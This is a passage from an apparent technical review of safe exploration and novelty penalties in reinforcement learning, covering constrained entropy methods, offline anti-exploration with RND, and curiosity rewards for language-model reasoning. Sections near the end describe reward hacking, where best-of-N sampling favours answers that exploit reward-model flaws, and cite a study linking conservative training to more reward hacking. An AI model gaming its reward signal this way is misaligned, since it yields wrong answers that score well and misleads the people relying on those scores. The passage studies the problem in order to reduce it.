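*CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) maximises state entropy under a limit on expected cost. The agent estimates entropy from the distances between the states it has visited, and gives safety a weight that rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. In tests on five simulated tasks, with 10 runs of each, CEM was the only method that ended up both safe and thorough in its exploration. MEPOL, a leading method with no constraint, explored very well but broke the limit, and maps of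 its visits show that it covered the unsafe areas too. Two constrained methods that were not designed to maximise state entropy became safe but left much of the safe area unexplored in some tasks.

They then used the trained explorers as guides for agents learning a new task. Agents guided by MEPOL quickly earned high rewards but were hardly safer than agents learning from scratch. Those with an overcautious guide were safe but performed worse than agents with no guide. Agents guided by CEM were safe and learned quickly.

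In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a guide in a laboratory or simulator where accidents are acceptable. The guide receives a safety cost and a reward for moving to states far from its current one. This reward is closer to RIDE's, which favours large changes, than to a count of visits. In the real task, the guide collects the first data and takes over when the student agent begins to act unsafely. They prove that a guide that is safe in the laboratory is also safe in the real task, provided that the laboratory reproduces everything relevant to safety. In *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) extend constrained entropy maximisation to teams of agents. They report up to 50% fewer unsafe behaviours, with task performance at least as good as that of common alternatives.

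*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) uses a small grid world to show that the exploration objective itself can lead an agent into danger. The grid has four holes in the middle. Each step in a hole has a cost of 50, and each step elsewhere has a cost of −0.001. The average cost must stay at or below zero, so an agent can be in a hole for no more than about one step in 50,000. When the agent was trained to maximise entropy alone, with no penalty for exceeding this limit, its final policy visited the holes along with the rest of the grid. Adding the penalty produced a policy that avoided the holes and had only slightly lower entropy.

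Their method, called PGP, minimises

$$-\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \beta\,\big(\max\{0,\ \mathcal{R}(\pi)\}\big)^2$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, $\mathcal{R}$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A policy within the limit pays nothing. Wolf and colleagues compared PGP with a method that, like CEM, keeps adjusting the weight on safety, and whose policies swung back and forth across the limit. Over the last 1,000 rounds of training, PGP's policies were within 0.1 of the limit 97% of the time, and the other method's 65% of the time. A tolerance of 0.1 is looser than it sounds, since it allows about one step in 500 in a hole.

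Their theorem covers the policy at the end of training, so it gives no protection along the way. CEM has the same weakness, because its safety weight rises only when the agent has exceeded the limit. The methods therefore differ in when they are supposed to be safe:

| Method | When the cost limit should hold | What somebody must supply besides a cost signal |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | From the first episode in theory, after the warm-up in the image tests | A safe starting policy, or a place to warm up |
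| SOOPER | From the first episode | A prior policy that is safe wherever it takes over |
| Guided exploration | In the real task, but not in the laboratory | A laboratory with the same dangers |
| CEM and PGP | At the end of training | A place where accidents during training are acceptable |

### What has to come from outside

All of these methods need somebody to specify what counts as harm. If nobody has assigned a cost to broken vases, ActSafe will treat breaking one as safe, and its curiosity may lead it to do so. The theory for ActSafe assumes that the agent knows the whole cost function. Wendl and colleagues sketch an extension in which the agent learns the cost from examples and adds a margin for its uncertainty. This would provide the warning about unfamiliar places that ordinary safety critics don't, but somebody would still have to label the examples.

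The safe start is also hard to obtain. It can come from an accurate simulator, from existing recordings, or from a period of supervised learning during which somebody has to accept accidents. If no robot has ever entered a certain kind of building, the only safe policy available may be not to enter it.

The hardest requirement to check is that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Wendl and colleagues found that ensembles of neural networks gave reliable estimates in their experiments, and the race car results support this for one machine and one task. But the models in an ensemble learn from the same data and can make the same mistake. ActSafe uses their disagreement to set both the exploration bonus and the safety margin. If they all wrongly predict that a wet floor will behave like a dry one, they barely disagree, so the agent adds almost no safety margin when crossing the floor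 and gets almost no bonus for the exploration that might expose the error.

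## Unfamiliarity used as a penalty instead of a reward

ActSafe uses its model's uncertainty both as a reward for exploring and as a penalty counted against the safety limit. Other systems apply only a penalty. They measure unfamiliarity using much the same networks as a curious agent, but subtract the result from the reward, so the agent stays close to familiar situations. Researchers have done this most often for agents that cannot explore at all.

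### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recordings of earlier behaviour, such as medical records, and tries nothing itself. To estimate the value of a recorded action, it adds the action's reward $r$ to the discounted value of the action it rates highest in the next state, which may be one the recordings never show. The network's estimates for unrecorded actions are guesses. Some are far too high, and the agent selects these because it takes the maximum. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't, so the error remains and spreads to the value estimates of the states that lead there.

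Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed subtracting an exploration bonus $b$ to prevent this. Subtracting it from the reward of the recorded action would achieve almost nothing, because recorded actions are familiar and their bonus is close to zero. They subtract it from the value of the next action instead:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\big)$$

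Suppose a driver in the recordings always braked at a certain point. Braking there is worth 10, but the network estimates that swerving would be worth 50. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the usual target for the preceding action is 45. If the penalty is 0 for braking and 60 for swerving, the target falls to 9, which is correct for a driver who brakes.

Any novelty bonus could serve as $b$, and *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a pseudo-count. Rezaeifar and colleagues first tried RND on the state and action together, but its errors hardly differed between recorded and random actions. They then switched to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an action and reconstructs it, and used the reconstruction error as the penalty. They tested this on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots,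 where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Their method averaged 50.3 on running and walking tasks, compared with 52.3 for CQL, a leading method that directly lowers the values of unrecorded actions. On tasks with a robot hand, their method averaged 42.6, compared with 40.3 for CQL.

### Why RND failed at first

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues repeated the test in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) and got the opposite result. Their RND separated recorded actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks. In the earlier team's published code, the predictor had two fewer layers than the target network. A predictor that is too small cannot match the target even on familiar data, so its error is high everywhere. This could explain the earlier result, but Nikulin and colleagues could not confirm it because the earlier paper did not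 list its final settings.

Agents still scored poorly with RND as a penalty, even when RND could distinguish the actions. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the task and trained the actor, the network that chooses actions, almost entirely to minimize the penalty. Recorded actions have the smallest penalty, so the actor should have learned to copy them. With most designs of the target network it did not, and sometimes its actions moved further from the recordings.

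The actor learns to reduce the penalty by following its gradient. When the target network received the state and action concatenated into one input, the gradient was noisy and pointed towards the recorded action only when the actor was already close to it. The gradient became smooth with a technique called FiLM, which uses the state to rescale and shift the features that the network computes from the action. Curious agents had not run into this problem because they receive the bonus as an ordinary reward after a visit, whereas an anti-exploration penalty also needs a gradient that leads the actor back to familiar actions.

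With this change, the method averaged 85.2 over 18 sets of D4RL recordings, matching a method that needs up to 50 value networks. CQL averaged 73.6, and SAC, the underlying algorithm, averaged 16.2 without a penalty. The gap was largest on recordings of an expert controlling a two-legged walking robot. SAC overrated actions the expert had not taken and scored 0.7, while the version with the RND penalty scored 114.3.

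### Gaps that look familiar

An RND penalty can still miss unfamiliar places. In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained RND on points arranged in a ring and found that the error was also low in the empty middle. The predictor had extrapolated the target correctly into a region where it had no data. The penalty would therefore be low in the middle even if it were dangerous.

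Their analysis, which treats both networks as infinitely wide, shows that the error depends on how the two interact. The predictor and target usually have the same design, so the target tends to vary in ways that the predictor easily continues beyond its data. Jeong and colleagues replaced the target network with random waves,

$$f_j(x) = \sqrt{2}\,\cos(\omega_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

and control the frequencies $\omega_j$ through a bandwidth, $\alpha$. A smaller bandwidth gives faster waves, which are harder to extrapolate, so the error rises closer to the data.

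This raised the average on the same 18 sets of recordings to 87.8, from 82.5 for RND in the scores they used for comparison. On a set of maze tasks, it scored 76.6 and RND scored 61.0. They chose the bandwidth separately for each set of recordings, which may account for some of the gain. The improved signal also helped when they gave it a positive sign and used it as an exploration bonus. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent kept improving after agents with other bonuses levelled off, and on a task where a robot arm pushes an object, it was the only one to reach 80% success.

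The noisy-TV problem also affects novelty penalties. If an observation includes $q$ irrelevant random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected similarity between two views of the same place is $(1+2\sigma^2/\alpha^2)^{-q/2}$. With ten such numbers and $\sigma$ equal to the bandwidth $\alpha$, this is about 0.004, where 1 means identical. A curious agent might keep returning to such a place, while an agent with the penalty might avoid it even though it is familiar.

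### Paying a language model for surprising answers

Researchers use both signs on language models. One common way to train a model to reason is to have it answer problems with known solutions and reward it for each correct answer. The model often settles early on a few ways of solving problems and stops trying others. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, counter this by paying the model for answers that it was itself unlikely to give. For an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) to a question $q$, the bonus is

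$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gave each token. If every token had a probability of 0.9, $B$ is 0.11, and if every token had a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69. The total reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for correctness, $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ sets its cap, and $\omega_t$ is a weight that falls during training.

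Without the cap, the model could earn more from strange text than from correct answers. With $\kappa = 3$, $\alpha = \omega_t = 1$, and a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the bonus can never exceed 0.33. A wrong answer earns −0.67 if it was surprising and −0.89 if the model was confident, so its total reward is negative either way. A right answer earns 1.33 if surprising and 1.11 if not, so unusual solutions that work earn the most and confident mistakes the least.

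Dai and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model and tested it on four sets of math problems. The bonus raised its average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. Accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points on each of two years of the AIME, an American competition, which is less than one question in a 30-question exam. The chance of solving a 2024 AIME problem at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 41.9% to 48.5%, as would be expected if the model had learned more varied approaches. A second bonus, based on disagreement among several estimates of an answer's value, raised another algorithm's average from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 estimates but had almost no effect with two.

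The bonus helped only when its weight decreased during training. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. Keeping the weight high at first and then removing it abruptly worked best. Dai and colleagues also tried counting hashed answers, much as earlier researchers had counted hashed Atari screens, but most answers fell into the same few cells because the hashed summaries barely differed between lines of reasoning.

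Rewarding curiosity carries little risk in this setting because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem harms nobody and a reliable program marks it wrong. The cap limits the bonus relative to the score, so it protects the model only as far as the scores are correct.

### Penalising untypical answers

For many tasks, no program can check the answer, so developers use a reward model, a network trained to estimate how good an answer is. A simple way to use one is best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes $N$ answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Answers improve at first as $N$ grows, but the reward model has flaws, and a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer that benefits from one. Suppose one answer in 200 has some feature that the reward model greatly overrates. The chance of getting at least one such answer is 2% with four samples and 92% with 512.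 Choosing answers that score well for the wrong reasons is a form of reward hacking.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise answers that are unlike those the language model normally gives. They take the output $T(x,y)$ of one of the reward model's inner layers for a question $x$ and an answer $y$, and train a smaller predictor $P$ to reproduce it on ordinary answers. The corrected score is

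$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is RND with the sign reversed and with a trained network in place of the random target. The predictor trains once, in advance, and needs no correct answers.

They tested the method with a three-billion-parameter language model. They trained the predictor only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best number of samples and then at 512 samples.

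| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. On the two harder tests, the system did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward model. Selecting answers by reward score had become harmful on those tests, especially on BigBench-Hard, where choosing the highest-scoring of 512 samples left fewer than 2% of answers correct.

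In one example, the reward model ranked a long, step-by-step solution first out of 1,000 answers, although it was wrong and did not present its result in the required format. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. In another case, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. The penalty may therefore work partly by detecting the expected format. It does not directly measure whether an answer is correct, and it would also lower the score of a correct but unusual solution, which is the kind CDE rewards most.

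Random features did much worse. At the same penalty strength, accuracy with 512 samples was 81.0% when the predictor imitated the reward model's features and 74.9% when it imitated a random network. The random version did not beat the best result of the reward model alone at any strength. Yu and colleagues conclude that random features don't meaningfully separate typical from untypical text. The reward model's own features describe the properties that its score depends on, so an unusual value suggests that the score may be wrong. A random network can react just as strongly to an odd choice of names in a word problem, even though the names don't affect the score.

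The larger predictors reproduced the features about twice as accurately as the small ones, but they were not better at detecting unusual answers. With 512 samples, accuracy was 78.4% to 80.2% with the larger predictors and 81.3% to 82.2% with the small ones. Yu and colleagues think the larger predictors also reproduced the features of unusual answers, which is the fault that Jeong and colleagues found in the middle of the ring.

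### A driving system that hands over control

Penalizing unfamiliar actions does little to help a car that is already in an unfamiliar place. SAGE, a driving system that Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, hands control to an expert instead. The expert can be a person, a rule-based controller or a separately trained policy.

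SAGE uses an ensemble of models to predict what will happen over the next few steps. From these predictions it computes a signal that Hu and colleagues call fear:

$$F_t = \beta\,\hat c_t + (1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma_t$$

where $\hat c_t$ is the predicted chance of a safety violation, such as a collision, $\hat\sigma_t$ is the models' uncertainty, and $\beta$ weights the two. Curiosity, $C_t$, is the error in predicting the next state. It earns no reward, and serves only to set the threshold at which the expert takes over:

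$$\tau_t = \tau_{\max} - \rho(C_t)\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})$$

The function $\rho$ rescales curiosity relative to its recent values. Suppose the threshold can range from 0.3 to 0.7 and fear is 0.5. On a road the system predicts well, with $\rho = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.62, so fear is below it and the system drives on. After several bad predictions, with $\rho = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.38, so fear is above it and the expert takes over. The system later learns from the expert's driving and gives more weight to actions it estimates are better than its own.

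The fear signal can be unreliable in unfamiliar places. Hu and colleagues calculate $\hat\sigma_t$ by averaging the spread that each model predicts, and that spread can reflect ordinary randomness as much as missing knowledge. As in ActSafe, the estimate also stays low if all the models make the same mistake. Curiosity can compensate by comparing the prediction with what happened, but the car has already acted by then. Curiosity can therefore make the system hand over sooner only after the first surprise.

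Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on simulated traffic based on recordings from the company Waymo, including versions they altered to make other vehicles cut in dangerously. In altered scenarios it had not trained on, SAGE collided in 13.2% of runs, compared with 43.8% for standard SAC and 29.0% for an earlier method with a fear signal but no expert. In another simulation, they moved SAGE to a new route after 1,000 episodes. The fear signal and the number of takeovers rose at once, then declined as SAGE learned, and its performance fell less than that of the other methods. On a small real vehicle, SAGE reached its goal in all 80 trials across four indoor courses, while another method that also learned from expert corrections succeeded in 70.

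These results support learning from an expert who steps in at dangerous moments. They provide little evidence about curiosity's role, because Hu and colleagues report no version with a fixed threshold. The researchers also warn that fear may be inaccurate when sensors fail or a situation is highly unusual, and help may then come too late.

### What the agent does not find out

Repeated visits shrink a novelty bonus, but a novelty penalty persists because it discourages the visits that would shrink it. If an agent avoids a door because it has never opened it, the door stays unfamiliar and the penalty stays just as large, so it never finds the storeroom, like the Golden Handcuffs agent.

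The same limit appears in the theory of offline learning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates values as MBIE-EB does but subtracts the uncertainty term instead of adding it. The resulting policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if their true value is high. In return, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic agent can do nearly as well as any policy that the recorded data cover well. It has no such guarantee for policies that the data cover poorly.

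Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 trips by one route, with an average reward of 6, and four trips by another, with an average reward of 9. With a penalty of $10/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trips by a route, the first route scores 5.9 and the second scores 4, so the agent takes the first. That is sensible if the four trips were lucky, but if the second route is better, the agent will never learn that. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that optimism may do better than pessimism when the recorded behaviour rarely included the good actions.

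One response is to penalise only the unfamiliar actions that look bad. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, detect unfamiliar actions by how badly a generative model reconstructs them. They then predict where each one would lead, suppress those with poor predicted results and encourage the rest. The method did better than earlier ones on standard tests, especially with recordings of mediocre behaviour. But it depends on predictions about actions nobody has recorded, and a wrong prediction could make it encourage an action it should suppress.

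Another option is to relax the penalty after training, but a cautious start may not make later learning safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports more reward hacking in language models that began with more conservative training, but it covers only three settings, and some of its measurements contradict its explanation.

Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, combine both signs in one reward. Their agent gains by moving towards greater uncertainty until it reaches a chosen level, $U_{\text{mid}}$, and beyond that level it gains by moving back. With $U(s)$ as the uncertainty in state $s$, the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

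$$\alpha(s)\,\nabla U(s)\cdot(s'-s) \;+\; \beta(s)\,\big(W\nabla U(s)\big)\cdot(s'-s)$$

The gradient $\nabla U$ points towards greater uncertainty, and $\alpha$ is positive below the chosen level of uncertainty and negative above it. With this term alone, the agent could stop at the boundary, because moving along it doesn't change the uncertainty. The matrix $W$ therefore rotates the gradient to point along the boundary, and $\beta$ is largest there, so the second term rewards the agent for continuing to move along it. The policy stays fixed during this exploration, so engineers can test it beforehand and use the new data for later training.

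In a simulated two-dimensional world, the agent approached an uncertain region, moved along its edge and then continued to its goal. Roknilamouki and colleagues wrote the uncertainty map by hand, whereas a real agent would have to estimate it. Someone must also set $U_{\text{mid}}$ below the level at which mistakes become unrecoverable. As with ActSafe, a sheer edge is hard to handle because the agent's uncertainty may still be moderate when it takes the fatal step.
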